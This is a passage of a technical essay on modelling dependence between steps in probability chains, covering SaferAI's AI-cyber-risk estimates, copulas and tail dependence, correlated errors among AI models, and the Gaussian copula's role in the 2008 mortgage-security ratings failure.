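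For each factor, experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They do this for several levels of AI capability, each defined by the hardest benchmark task the AI can solve. The analysts fit a distribution to every answer. For each run of the simulation, they pick one expert at random and draw all the factors from that expert's distributions. This requires every expert to answer every question, so SaferAI keeps one group for the whole exercise.

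If an expert is pessimistic about every factor, the pessimistic values stay together, as they did when Froolow multiplied each respondent's own answers. The covariance between any two factors has two parts:

cov(x, y) = average covariance within each expert's beliefs + covariance between the experts' mean estimates

Drawing from one expert at a time keeps the second part. The first part is zero in these models because once the simulation has picked an expert, it draws that expert's factors independently.

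Suppose one expert gives two steps a probability of 0.2 each and another gives them 0.8 each. The method returns 0.34, which is the correct average of their products, 0.04 and 0.64. Now suppose a single expert thinks both steps have a probability of 0.2 if defenders are competent and 0.8 if they aren't, and considers the two cases equally likely. The uncertainty is the same, so the answer should still be 0.34, but the method returns 0.25. It preserves disagreement between experts but loses any doubt that a single expert has about several steps at once. If all the experts share that doubt, the method will miss most of the dependence.

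*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of the time already raised the expected harm. Nine human experts made the estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. For the others, SaferAI used estimates from language models prompted to play experts with different backgrounds.

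These simulated experts expressed less uncertainty than the humans did. If they also disagree less with one another, drawing from one expert at a time will preserve less covariance. Human experts disagreed far more about the numbers of attackers and attempts and the amount of damage than about probabilities, which can't go above 1. Factors that vary more can have larger covariances, so dependence among attackers, attempts and damage could matter more than dependence between the steps of the attack.

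### What SaferAI treats as independent

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the covariance between the number of attackers and the probability of success, though they would expect an attack that works more often to attract more people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that either 100 attackers succeed 1% of the time or 300 attackers succeed 9% of the time, with equal probability. If each attacker makes one attempt, the average number of successes is 14. Multiplying the average number of attackers (200) by the average success rate (5%) gives 10.

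They also treat alternative routes into a network as independent, except where the routes share a step. Positive dependence between routes lowers the attacker's chance of success rather than raising it, because only one route needs to work. If each of two routes has a 50% chance of working, at least one works 75% of the time when they are independent, but only 50% of the time when they succeed or fail together. Ignoring dependence can therefore make a model overstate some probabilities and understate others.

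SaferAI tries to avoid some dependence when it designs the chain. It leaves out steps whose failure would repeat the failure of an earlier one, and it asks for each probability given that the previous steps succeeded. An attacker may have to move between computers several times, and a method that worked once will often work again, so Murray and colleagues ask for a single probability that covers all the moves instead of multiplying a separate probability for each.

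Murray and colleagues recommend adding a common parent to the Bayesian network for causes that several factors share, such as the attacker's skill. They mention copulas, functions that join separate distributions into a joint one, for cases where no one can identify the shared cause, but decided against them for simplicity. In a 2026 forum discussion of the project, the team added that experts would also have to estimate the copula's parameters, and the team wasn't sure that badly estimated parameters would be better than none.

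A commenter in that discussion thought that how attackers, companies and governments might react was a bigger problem than the missing parameters. If attacks became very profitable, their number might rise sharply, and if losses grew large enough, companies would spend more on defence and governments might intervene. SaferAI's models hold defences constant. The commenter thought that experts would take such reactions into account if asked for the total yearly damage, and that agreement on narrow questions could hide disagreement about the model that combines the answers.

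The team answered that experts found narrow questions easier, and that with a broad question each expert might have a different scenario in mind. A direct estimate of the total also doesn't show which steps the risk comes from. The team hopes to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct totals to calibrate the detailed models. If the direct totals were consistently higher than the products of the same experts' factors, possible explanations would include missing covariance and routes to harm that the model leaves out.

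## Copulas: separating dependence from the individual probabilities

A copula is a function that joins quantities and describes all the dependence between them. With a copula, a forecaster can set the marginal probability of every step first, then choose the dependence, and later revise either without changing the other. Murray and colleagues left copulas out of their models.

The inputs have to be marginal probabilities, so Carlsmith's conditional figures can't go in as they stand.

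### Sklar's theorem

Let F₁(x₁) be the probability that the first quantity is at or below x₁, and so on for the others. Let F(x₁, …, xₙ) be the probability that every quantity is at or below its own level. Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that every joint distribution has a copula C for which

F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ))

The theorem's converse also holds, so any copula combined with any set of separate distributions gives a valid joint distribution, as Torre, Marelli and colleagues (2018) explain in *A general framework for data-driven uncertainty quantification under complex input dependencies*.

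Each Fₖ(xₖ) is a rank between 0 and 1, the share of the kth quantity's distribution at or below xₖ. The copula is the joint distribution of these ranks. For example, the copula of the damage from a cyberattack and the time defenders need to respond determines how often both are in their worst tenth, but not how many dollars or hours the worst tenth corresponds to. Measuring damage by its logarithm would leave the copula unchanged.

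Rank correlations therefore depend only on the copula, while ordinary correlation also depends on the separate distributions. This difference arises in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) with probabilities that language models give as answers. Converting them to normal scores, meaning the values with the same ranks on a bell curve, preserves their order but not the distances between them, so the scores have a different ordinary correlation from the original probabilities.

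A joint distribution of continuous quantities has exactly one copula, but a joint distribution of yes-or-no events has infinitely many. For a step with probability p, written as 1 or 0 as before, the only value F takes between 0 and 1 is 1 − p. The joint distribution of two steps therefore fixes the copula at only one point, and many copulas pass through that point. This doesn't matter for two steps, because all those copulas give the same joint probability. With three or more steps, copulas that agree on every pair can give different probabilities for the whole chain.

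### The Gaussian copula for yes-or-no steps

The most common choice is the Gaussian copula, which takes its dependence from the multivariate normal distribution. For a chain, the construction has three stages:

1. Give each step k a hidden score Zₖ, drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1).
2. Set a threshold tₖ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pₖ), where pₖ is the step's marginal probability and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below x. The step happens if its score is above the threshold. A marginal of 0.5 gives a threshold of 0, and a marginal of 0.01 gives 2.33.
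3. Correlate the scores. The total is the probability that every score is above its threshold.

The thresholds depend only on the marginals, and the correlations affect only the dependence. For six steps, this approach needs six marginals and 15 correlations, or 21 numbers, compared with 63 for an unrestricted joint distribution. Clemen and Reilly (1999) recommended it to decision analysts largely because it needs fewer judgements and doesn't make them search for conditional independence. *Modeling dependence in sparse time series of Insurance Claims* (2026) also notes that a Gaussian copula is usable when only correlations are known.

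The 15 correlations have to be consistent with one another. If the correlation is 0.9 between the first and second scores and 0.9 between the second and third, it must be at least 0.62 between the first and third. An expert who judges each pair separately can easily break this rule.

The one-factor version avoids the problem by building every score from a shared part W and a part εₖ that belongs to one step:

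Zₖ = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × εₖ

W and all the ε's are independent standard normal draws, and ρ is between 0 and 1. The square roots keep each score's variance at ρ + (1 − ρ) = 1. Any two scores have only W in common, so their correlation is ρ. Once W has a known value w, the steps are independent, and step k has probability

qₖ(w) = Φ( (√ρ × w − tₖ) / √(1 − ρ) )

This is a shared-factor model with W as the factor, so the total is again the average of the product of the q's. *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation* (2026) uses the same structure for loans. Each step is a borrower's default, and W might stand for the state of the economy.

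A factor such as alignment difficulty affects some steps more than others. To allow for this, we can give each step k its own number aₖ between −1 and 1, replacing √ρ with aₖ and √(1 − ρ) with √(1 − aₖ²). The scores for steps j and k then have correlation aⱼ × aₖ. aₖ is negative if the factor makes step k less likely. This version uses 12 numbers for six steps, a probability and an aₖ for each.

In one case the total needs no integration. Suppose every marginal is 0.5 and ρ is 0.5. The thresholds are zero, so step k happens if W + εₖ is positive, which is the same as W being larger than −εₖ. A standard normal draw with its sign reversed is still a standard normal draw. All n steps therefore happen only if W is the largest of n + 1 draws from the same distribution. Each draw is equally likely to be the largest, so

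Total = 1 / (n + 1)

For six steps that is 1/7, or 14.3%, as in the earlier model where all steps share one unknown probability q. The two models are the same, because here q is Φ(W), which is uniform between 0 and 1.

### Score correlation and event correlation

In this example the scores have a correlation of 0.5, but the events have a correlation of 1/3. Two steps both happen with probability 1/3, so the formula for yes-or-no events gives (1/3 − 1/4) / (1/4) = 1/3. The events are less correlated because how far a score is from its threshold doesn't affect them, only which side it is on.

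The gap between the score correlation ρ and the event correlation depends on the events' individual probabilities. If both are 0.5, the event correlation is (2/π) × arcsin(ρ). If both are 0.01, a score correlation of 0.5 gives an event correlation of only 0.12, but the two events still happen together 13 times as often as they would if they were independent.

Confusing the two correlations can change a total considerably. Suppose an expert correctly judges that six steps with marginals of 0.5 have event correlations of 1/3, and an analyst enters 1/3 as the score correlation. The total comes out at 9% instead of 14.3%.

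Unequal marginals keep the correlation between events below 1, as in the example of the rain and the late trains, but the correlation between scores can still reach 1. At a score correlation of 1, all the steps have the same score, so a less likely step happens only when a more likely one does. With marginals of 0.5 and 0.1, this gives a joint probability of 0.1 and an event correlation of only 1/3.

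### Tail dependence

Two copulas can have the same rank correlation and still differ greatly in how often extreme values occur together. The conditional exceedance probability measures this. It is the probability that one quantity is above a stated level, say the start of its top 1%, given that another is above its own. Tail dependence is the limit of this probability as both levels become more and more extreme:

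λ = limit, as u approaches 1, of P(X₁ is above its u-quantile | X₂ is above its u-quantile)

The u-quantile is the value below which a share u of the distribution lies. For a Gaussian copula, λ is zero whenever the score correlation is below 1, a property that became notorious after mortgage-security ratings failed in 2008.

The Student t copula starts with the same correlated normal scores, then divides all of them by one shared random number, √(V/ν). V is the sum of the squares of ν further standard normal draws, and ν is called the degrees of freedom. A small divisor moves every score away from zero at once, so extreme values tend to occur together, even if the score correlation is zero. As ν grows, the divisor gets close to 1 and the copula approaches the Gaussian copula.

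The t copula treats its two tails alike. The Gumbel copula does not. For two quantities with ranks u and v, it is

C(u, v) = exp( −[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ) )

At θ = 1 the quantities are independent. At higher values, upper-tail dependence is 2 − 2^(1/θ) and lower-tail dependence is zero. This could suit quantities that go wrong together under severe stress but are only loosely linked when things go well.

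The table compares the three copulas at the same Kendall's tau, 1/3. Kendall's tau is a rank correlation, defined as the probability that two random cases fall in the same order on both quantities minus the probability that they fall in opposite orders. A tau of 1/3 corresponds to a score correlation of 0.5 for the Gaussian and t copulas and to θ = 1.5 for the Gumbel.

| One quantity is in its top | Chance the other is too: Gaussian | t, 4 degrees of freedom | Gumbel |
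|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 10% | 32% | 38% | 46% |
| 1% | 13% | 29% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 41% |
| limit | 0% | 25% | 41% |

If two safeguards each fail one time in 100, the row for the top 1% gives joint failures about once in 770 trials under the Gaussian copula, once in 350 under the t and once in 240 under the Gumbel. Independent safeguards would fail together once in 10,000 trials, so joint failures are about 13 times as frequent under the Gaussian copula, even though it has zero tail dependence. An analyst who knew only the rank correlation could be wrong about the joint failure rate by a factor of three.

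The t copula's heavier tails matter much less for steps with a probability near one half. If every marginal is exactly 0.5, the thresholds are zero. Dividing a score by a positive number never moves it across zero, so the Gaussian and t copulas then give identical totals for any number of steps.

Using a single ν or θ for every pair is a severe restriction when there are many variables. Demarta and McNeil, in *The t Copula and Related Copulas*, describe versions of the t copula that allow the dependence to vary more. Vine copulas are more flexible still because they build a joint distribution out of two-variable copulas, each of which can come from a different family. For six variables, a vine uses five copulas for ordinary pairs, four for pairs given one other variable, three for pairs given two others, and so on, for 15 in total.

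Torre and colleagues tested vines on simulated trusses, the triangular frames that hold up roofs and bridges, under loads whose dependence was not Gaussian. Assuming a Gaussian copula gave wrong probabilities of collapse, and better simulation methods couldn't correct them because the error was in the inputs. Vines gave probabilities much closer to the true ones, even when an algorithm had to infer the vines' structure from a limited number of observations. A forecaster of AI catastrophe has no such observations and would have to judge, for example, how strongly two steps depend on each other given the outcomes of three others.

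### What pairwise correlations leave open

When three steps have marginals of 0.5 and every pair is independent, the total probability T that all three happen can be anything from 0 to 0.25. The two-coin example at the start gave the two extremes. Each pair happens without the third step with probability 0.25 − T, each step happens alone with probability T, and none happens with probability 0.25 − T, so all of these probabilities are valid throughout that range. A Gaussian copula can produce only T = 0.125, because its normal scores are fully independent when their correlations are zero.

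Positive correlation leaves a similar gap. Each row below is a model in which six steps share one unknown probability. In every row, each step has an overall probability of 50%, and any two steps happen together one time in three.

| Source of the dependence | Total |
|---|---|
| 25% chance that no step can happen; otherwise each has probability 2/3 | 6.6% |
| Two equally likely states, in which each step has probability 79% or 21% | 12.0% |
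| Gaussian or t copula with a score correlation of 0.5 | 14.3% |
| Gumbel copula with θ = 1.5 | 18.8% |
| 25% chance that every step is certain; otherwise each has probability 1/3 | 25.1% |

The first and last rows give the lowest and highest totals possible for models of this kind. The first row could represent a safeguard that sometimes blocks the whole chain, and the last a common cause that sometimes makes the whole chain inevitable. A forecaster who knew every marginal and every pairwise correlation exactly still couldn't tell which of the two is closer to the truth, but could rule out the 1.6% that comes from independence.

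Models that agree on every pair of steps have less room to differ when the chain is short. In the earlier example with hard and easy alignment, the probability that all three steps happen was 0.26. A Gaussian copula with a score correlation of 0.54 matches that example's probability for each pair of steps, and it gives exactly the same probability for all three. This is because, in both models, swapping "happens" and "doesn't happen" for every step leaves the probabilities unchanged. For three steps with marginals of 0.5, that symmetry and the pair probabilities together determine the result. The two models give different results for chains of four or more steps.

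For rare events, the choice of dependence model can make a large difference even when there are only three events. With the same event correlation as before, all three pumps fail together about once in 3,700 trials under a Gaussian copula, once in 1,000 under the beta-factor model and once in 4,800 with a Beta distribution. Frey and McNeil compared models of loan defaults and concluded that the mechanism behind the dependence matters at least as much for the overall loss as the individual default probabilities do.

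### Copulas in AI risk models

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, used a Gaussian copula to model an imaginary company that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Perrier chose "lookalike" distributions based on comparable processes and gave the AI versions a small chance of extreme failure, about 2% for forecasting and picking. Perrier also assumed a moderate correlation between forecasting errors and picking times, and a weaker one between picking and delivery. None of the model was based on data on AI failures.

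Using AI at all three stages lowered the chance of a total cost above 30 units from 17% to 5%, but raised the average cost in the worst 5% of cases from 50 to 63. The heavier tail largely reflects the rare failures that Perrier put into the AI distributions. Because the comparison changes those distributions along with any correlations, we can't tell from it how much the copula contributes.

Other proposals also have trouble finding inputs. Touzet and colleagues suggest copulas for correlated failures across many AI agents, but warn that the right one can be hard to select. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) considers Gaussian, t and other copulas for losses that hit many users of an AI product at once, such as those from a faulty model update. It finds no historical record for estimating tail dependence and recommends analogies with cloud outages and similar incidents. *Agentic AI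 Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats agents that run on the same base model as having a failure correlation near 1, so a bank with many such agents would get no credit for spreading its risk among them.

Researchers can estimate the dependence between language models' wrong answers because the models produce them in large numbers. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether to approve or reject factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions. For each pair of models, they found the score correlation that would reproduce how often the two voted alike. It averaged about 0.6 among open-weight models from different families. For repeated answers from the same model, the median correlation was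 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. This gives some support to treating copies of one model as failing together, though not in every case.

Li and Hai then estimated the model on half of the items and predicted the losses of voting committees on the other half. Each loss combines wrong approvals and wrong rejections, weighted by their costs.

| Model of dependence | Typical prediction error | Share of variation explained |
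|---|---|---|
| independence | 0.193 | 84.0% |
| one factor, same correlation for every pair | 0.148 | 90.6% |
| Gaussian copula, separate correlation for every pair | 0.088 | 96.7% |

The single shared factor achieved less than half of the possible reduction in error because it forced every pair to have the same correlation. But the full version's estimated correlations were often inconsistent with each other and needed adjusting, and there was no usable estimate for pairs that included a model which approved or rejected nearly everything.

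Better predictions improved the committees' decisions only modestly. With a simple majority vote, the average loss was 60.25 on the study's scale. Choosing the required number of approvals based on the costs, while still assuming independence, cut the loss to 52.50. Accounting for dependence lowered it further to 50.77.

Correlation also limits how much a larger committee can reduce error. If each member is right with probability p, above one half, and the score correlation is ρ, the error of a majority vote approaches Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ) as the committee grows. For models that are right 80% of the time with a score correlation of 0.6, that limit is about 14%, compared with 20% for one model. Under independence it would be zero. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) derives the same limit for the best possible way of combining the answers. In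 its example, a group of mostly GPT models averaging 81% accuracy gets a medical question wrong because its members share a mistake, while a mixed group averaging 72% gets its question right.

Li and Hai measured their correlations on 1,557 test items with known answers. Correlations like these could help estimate the probability of a step like "several AI monitors all miss the same warning sign", if real warning signs resemble the test items. They can't be used to estimate the correlation between that step and a government's failure to respond.

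## Gaussian copulas in mortgage-security ratings before 2008

Before 2008, credit rating agencies used Gaussian copulas to estimate how often loans, and securities made from loans, would default together. Investors relied on the agencies' ratings when they bought hundreds of billions of dollars of these securities, and many of the ones rated safest failed when US house prices fell. The copula was only one of several things that went wrong, though people still cite the episode as proof that copulas are dangerous.

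### Pools, tranches and CDOs

A mortgage pool is a collection of home loans whose payments go to investors. The bank that sets it up divides the investors' claims into tranches, which absorb losses in a fixed order. Suppose a pool has 1,000 equal loans and, for simplicity, a loan that defaults pays nothing. The junior tranche bears the first 50 defaults, the mezzanine tranche the next 100, and the senior tranche only those beyond 150. Junior investors get a higher interest rate for taking the first losses.

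Suppose each loan in a pool of 1,000 has a 5% chance of default. If defaults are independent, between 30 and 70 loans will nearly always default, and the senior tranche is almost perfectly safe. If the loans all default together or not at all, the senior tranche loses everything 5% of the time. The average loss is 50 loans in both cases. For a given default rate, the safety of the senior tranche therefore depends almost entirely on how defaults cluster.

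A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pools securities or loans and divides the claims on them into tranches. The CDOs that mattered most in the crisis pooled tranches of mortgage securities. According to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's (FCIC) 2011 report, banks had trouble selling the lower tranches of mortgage securities, mostly rated BBB or A. So they bought such tranches from many different pools, put them into a CDO, and sold tranches of that. Rating agencies gave most of the new securities AAA, the highest grade, reasoning that if one BBB security went bad, another was very unlikely to go bad at the same time.

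CDOs soon became the main buyers of BBB mortgage tranches. The CDOs' own lower tranches were also hard to sell, and many went into further CDOs. The market called a CDO that invested heavily in other CDOs a "CDO squared".

### The large-pool formula

Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist, developed the first of these models between 1987 and 1991 for a firm that analysed bank loans to companies. MacKenzie and Spears (2013), in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, tell its history from documents and 114 interviews with people in the market. Vasicek gave each company a score representing the value of its assets, and assumed that the company defaults if its score ends up too low. The scores are correlated because all companies depend on the economy. This is the one-factor Gaussian copula, although nobody in finance called it that yet.

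Vasicek found a case that needs no simulation. If the pool is very large and every loan has the same default probability p and the same score correlation ρ, the borrowers' individual luck averages out. The share of loans that default then depends only on the shared factor W:

Share that defaults = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × W) / √(1 − ρ) )

Low values of W are bad years. The share is above some level x whenever W is below a cut-off, and W has a standard normal distribution, so

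P(share above x) = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(x)) / √ρ )

For the senior tranche above, p is 5% and x is 15%, so Φ⁻¹(p) is −1.645 and Φ⁻¹(x) is −1.036. With a score correlation of 0.05, the expression in the outer brackets is

(−1.645 + 0.975 × 1.036) / 0.224 = −2.84

which gives a probability of 0.2%. With a correlation of 0.30 it is −1.42, and the probability is 7.8%. The tranche is more than thirty times as likely to lose money, although no loan has become any riskier.

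Correlation also makes very good years more common. The chance that fewer than 2% of the loans default rises from about 6% to 45%. Correlation therefore helps junior investors, who lose money in an ordinary year but can't lose more than their stake in a terrible one.

### Li's paper and the agencies' models

The formula that later became notorious comes from *On Default Correlation* (Li 1999), which was published in a journal the following year. David Li, then at the RiskMetrics Group, objected to the usual practice of asking only whether two companies would both default within one year, because many contracts last much longer and the correlation between two defaults depends on the period chosen. He instead modelled the time until each company defaults. He took each company's distribution of default times from the market prices of its debt and joined the distributions with a copula.

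Li had trained as an actuary, and the idea came from life insurance. Insurers had priced annuities for couples as if the deaths of husband and wife were independent, though bereavement raises the risk of death. Li's former colleague Jacques Carriere and two co-authors had used copulas to model the dependence, which lowered the value of such an annuity by about 5%.

Li gives the example of a contract that pays a dollar if any of five companies defaults within two years. With the default rate he assumed, the contract is worth 58 cents if the companies are independent and 16 cents if they always default together. Dependence here lowers the probability of at least one default, as it lowers the probability that at least one of several alternative routes into a computer network succeeds.

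Li's paper is about companies and does not discuss mortgages. It lists several copulas and does not present the Gaussian as the right one. Li used the Gaussian because CreditMetrics, a risk system that J.P. Morgan released in 1997, already relied on it implicitly, which he showed in the paper. He also took his correlations from CreditMetrics.

Li's main addition was the timing of defaults, which the rating agencies did not need. Standard & Poor's introduced a Gaussian model called CDO Evaluator in November 2001. It simulated a single period, like CreditMetrics, and could run 100,000 scenarios on an ordinary PC in about two and a half minutes. According to MacKenzie and Spears, the agency moved to a model of Li's type only in December 2005. Fitch kept its single-period model, and Moody's seems to have done the same.

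Standard & Poor's set the correlation at 0.3 for two securities backed by the same kind of asset, such as subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit), and used the same figure for two companies in the same industry. The agencies had little data on how such securities default together, so they based their figures largely on judgement, as MacKenzie and Spears report in their companion article, *A device for being able to book P&L* (2013).

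A correlation of 0.3 was probably far too low for securities backed by large pools of subprime mortgages, even though it was higher than the 0.05 between loans in the example above. Pooling thousands of loans removes most of the risk peculiar to each borrower and leaves the risk they share. In the large-pool formula, a tranche fails if and only if W is below its cut-off, so two identical tranches from different pools with the same W would always fail together, even if the loans inside them had a correlation of only 0.05. Two large pools of subprime mortgages differ much less than two companies in one industry, which have separate managers, products and debts.

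### How errors grow from one layer to the next

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains that tranches are appealing because many of them can be far safer than the average asset in the pool. But it also shows, using the example of a CDO, that dividing a pool into tranches magnifies any mistake about the underlying assets. Applying the large-pool formula twice gives a sense of how fast mistakes can grow.

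Suppose the loans in each pool have a default rate of 5% and a score correlation of 0.10. A thin BBB tranche becomes worthless if more than 15% of the loans default, which has a probability of 1.8%. That is close to the 2% that MacKenzie and Spears give as a typical five-year default probability for a company with a low investment-grade rating such as BBB. A CDO buys BBB tranches from a great many pools, and its AAA tranche loses money if more than 30% of those tranches become worthless. Each pool has its own factor W, and the correlation between any two pools' factors is 0.30. The formula also applies to the CDO, with BBB tranches in place of loans.

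| Assumption changed | BBB tranche fails | AAA tranche of the CDO loses money |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.8% | 0.13% |
| 7% of loans default, not 5% | 6.0% | 2.1% |
| 10% of loans default, not 5% | 17% | 18% |
| correlation between loans is 0.20, not 0.10 | 5.4% | 1.7% |
| all pools have the same factor | 1.8% | 1.8% |

An analyst who puts the default rate at 5% when it is 7% understates loan losses by a factor of 1.4, the risk to the BBB tranche by a factor of more than 3, and the risk to the AAA tranche by a factor of 16. In the last row, every individual probability that went into the CDO is correct, but pooling provides no protection because the AAA tranche fails exactly when the BBB tranches do.

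The real securities behaved much more like the lower rows than the first. The FCIC found that the models had assumed good loans in one region would offset losses in another, but borrowers defaulted in large numbers across the country. Benmelech and Dlugosz's *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) puts write-downs at banks, insurers and asset managers at $520 billion, of which about $218 billion was on CDOs made from mortgage and similar securities. Citigroup lost $34 billion on these CDOs, the insurer AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and the Swiss bank UBS $22 billion. Much of the loss came from the tranches that were supposed to be safest, which some of the banks had kept.

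*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by a US Senate subcommittee, says that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had warned publicly about the mortgage market since 2003 but kept giving inflated ratings until July 2007, when they abruptly reversed course.

### Correlations and default rates from calm years

Pools of subprime mortgages dated only from the 1990s. The records the rating agencies used therefore covered a period of almost continuously rising house prices and one fairly mild recession. A borrower who can't pay but whose house has gained value can usually sell it or refinance, so defaults were bound to be rare in those years.

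A larger data set from the same years would not have solved this. In the one-factor model, all the loans in a given period share one value of W. A million loans from one housing boom give a precise estimate of the default rate in that boom, but almost no information about how much the rate varies between booms and slumps, which is what ρ measures. Estimating p from boom data also gives too low a figure. If the true default rate is 5% and ρ is 0.30, only 2.5% of loans default in a median year, and fewer in a good one.

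So the same gap in the data made both inputs too low, which makes it hard to separate their effects on the losses. The formula can at least show how sensitive a senior tranche is to each input and to the choice of copula. The t copula in the table has four degrees of freedom and, unlike the Gaussian, has tail dependence.

| Default rate | Score correlation | Copula | More than 15% default | More than 30% default |
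|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | Gaussian | 0.2% | 0.00002% |
| 5% | 0.05 | t | 8.8% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 0.30 | Gaussian | 7.8% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 0.30 | t | 10.2% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 0.05 | Gaussian | 11.2% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 0.30 | Gaussian | 22.5% | 6.2% |

Leaving out tail dependence causes a very large error if the correlation is only 0.05. If the correlation is 0.30, switching to a t copula makes much less difference, and doubling the default rate matters more than the switch. A Gaussian copula with a high enough correlation and a realistic default rate would have shown that many of these securities were dangerous. The agencies would have done better to correct those two inputs than to replace the copula, though the very safest tranches needed all three changes.

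Nickerson and Griffin (2017), in *Debt correlations in the wake of the financial crisis*, examine collateralised loan obligations (CLOs), which are CDOs made from company loans rather than mortgage securities. They report that the rating agencies assumed a default correlation of 0.01 for CLOs before the crisis and 0.03 after it. The paper's estimate is 0.12, which is higher because it includes both observable risk factors and "frailty", a hidden factor that raises many companies' default risk at once.

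These are correlations between defaults, so they aren't comparable with the 0.3 that Standard & Poor's used for scores. The two measures rise together, as Frye (2008) notes, but at a default rate of 5%, a score correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a default correlation of only about 0.10. At the same default rate, the three CLO figures correspond to score correlations of roughly 0.04, 0.12 and 0.35. With those score correlations, the chance that more than 15% of a large pool defaults would be 0.1%, 2.4% and 8.6% respectively.

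On this evidence, the agencies were at least as wrong about correlation in CLOs as in mortgage CDOs. Yet Froeba (2010), who had led the team that rated CLOs at Moody's, told the FCIC that most of them stayed highly stable throughout the crisis. As the team's former head, Froeba is not a neutral judge of its ratings, and one recession is a single draw of the shared factor. Still, the comparison suggests that assuming low correlations was not enough on its own to cause the disaster. CLOs hold loans directly, so they have one fewer layer of tranches in which errors can grow, and the agencies had much longer records of company defaults than of subprime mortgage defaults.

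### Incentives and gaming

Nearly everyone who helped make a CDO earned fees based on the volume sold. The rating agencies were also paid per deal, which gave them a reason not to look too hard for a higher correlation. It is hard to say how much this influenced the numbers, but correlations based on judgement left room for it.

Issuers also exploited the models. They could download Standard & Poor's software and test a CDO before submitting it. Two of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees had used optimisation programs to search for the pool with the highest interest that would still get large AAA tranches. Because high interest usually means that other investors consider a security risky, such a search tends to pick the securities whose risk the model understates the most. The agencies' errors would therefore not have averaged out over the securities in CDOs, even if they had done so over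 all mortgage securities.

The ratings then affected the loans. CDO managers outbid the traditional buyers of BBB tranches, who had examined the underlying mortgages carefully. Lenders found it easier to sell bad loans, and the historical default rate became a worse guide to new loans. MacKenzie and Spears call this "counterperformativity", meaning that using a model makes it less accurate.

### How much blame the formula deserves

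The popular account comes from *Recipe for Disaster*, a *Wired* article by the journalist Felix Salmon (2009). Salmon wrote that Li's formula would go down in history as instrumental in causing the losses. The headline went further and called it the formula that killed Wall Street. But Salmon didn't blame mathematics alone. He also wrote that people largely ignored warnings about the formula's limits because they were making so much money with it.

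MacKenzie and Spears think it is quite wrong to focus on Li, because the rating agencies had only partly adopted his kind of model by the time of the crisis. They also found that quants, the modellers in investment banks, were far from naive about it. Of the eight quants they interviewed before the crisis, five gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula. Four were negative, including two who had made important contributions to it. The fifth liked its convenience but admitted that it underestimates extreme events, and was experimenting with a t copula.

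The quants' most common complaint was that no single correlation could reproduce market prices. Traders had to enter a higher correlation for the safest tranche of a CDO than for the middle ones, although the model assumes one correlation for the whole pool. In hindsight, this looks like a warning that investors feared large clusters of defaults more than the model's prices implied. One interviewee's more mundane explanation was that nobody would bother with the paperwork for the tiny return that was fair on the safest tranche according to the model.

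They kept using the model because their banks were organised around it. Traders wanted to record the expected profit on a ten-year deal on the first day because their bonuses depended on it. Auditors allowed this more readily if the valuation came from the model everybody else used. J.P. Morgan's quants invented the version that became standard, but the bank adopted it internally only after its competitors had. O'Neil (2012), in *Quants, Models, and the Blame Game*, thought far too few people paid attention to such pressures.

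Five opinions is a small sample, and some may reflect an episode in May 2005 when the models briefly failed to match market prices and several hedge funds lost heavily. The opinions also can't settle who was to blame, because these quants worked in investment banks' derivatives departments, and the fatal losses were on mortgage CDOs, which often belonged to other departments. The derivatives departments typically lost around a billion dollars in the crisis, which a global bank can survive. A senior figure at one firm that managed mortgage CDOs stared blankly when asked about its correlation model, because the firm relied on the ratings and had no model of its own.

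MacKenzie and Spears put more weight on how the agencies divided the work. One group rated mortgage securities, and another then rated CDOs made from them, using the first group's ratings as inputs to methods designed for company debt. Nobody was responsible for working out what a national fall in house prices would do to both layers at once. This seems to me the best single explanation, because it accounts for both the low correlation assumed between securities and the unexamined default rates. On this account, the Gaussian copula was a real but secondary cause, because it made it easy to use a single modest correlation instead of analyzing the housing market.

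### What carries over to other chains

A forecaster who multiplies step probabilities faces the same problem if every past case comes from a time when the shared factor was favourable. The number of independent values of the factor that the evidence covers is a better guide than the number of cases, and for subprime mortgages it was roughly one.

The mistake about pooling can also occur outside finance. Suppose one step in a chain is "all the safety teams at a laboratory miss the problem" and another is "all the outside auditors miss it". Combining many people's judgements removes individual slips, so if either group fails, the most likely reason is something that affected everyone in it, such as a misleading test. The same thing may well affect the other group. A correlation that is sensible for one employee and one auditor is then too low for the two groups.

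The crisis also exposed a dependence between the probability of a loss and its size, which a list of yes-or-no steps leaves out. Before 2007, quants usually assumed that creditors would recover 40% of what a bankrupt company owed, so a pool could never lose more than 60% of its value, however many companies defaulted. During the crisis, the model could not reproduce the market prices of the safest tranches at any correlation. Quants repaired it by letting recoveries fall in bad states of the economy. Similarly, a factor that makes an accident more likely may also make it more harmful, and multiplying the average probability by the average harm omits this covariance.

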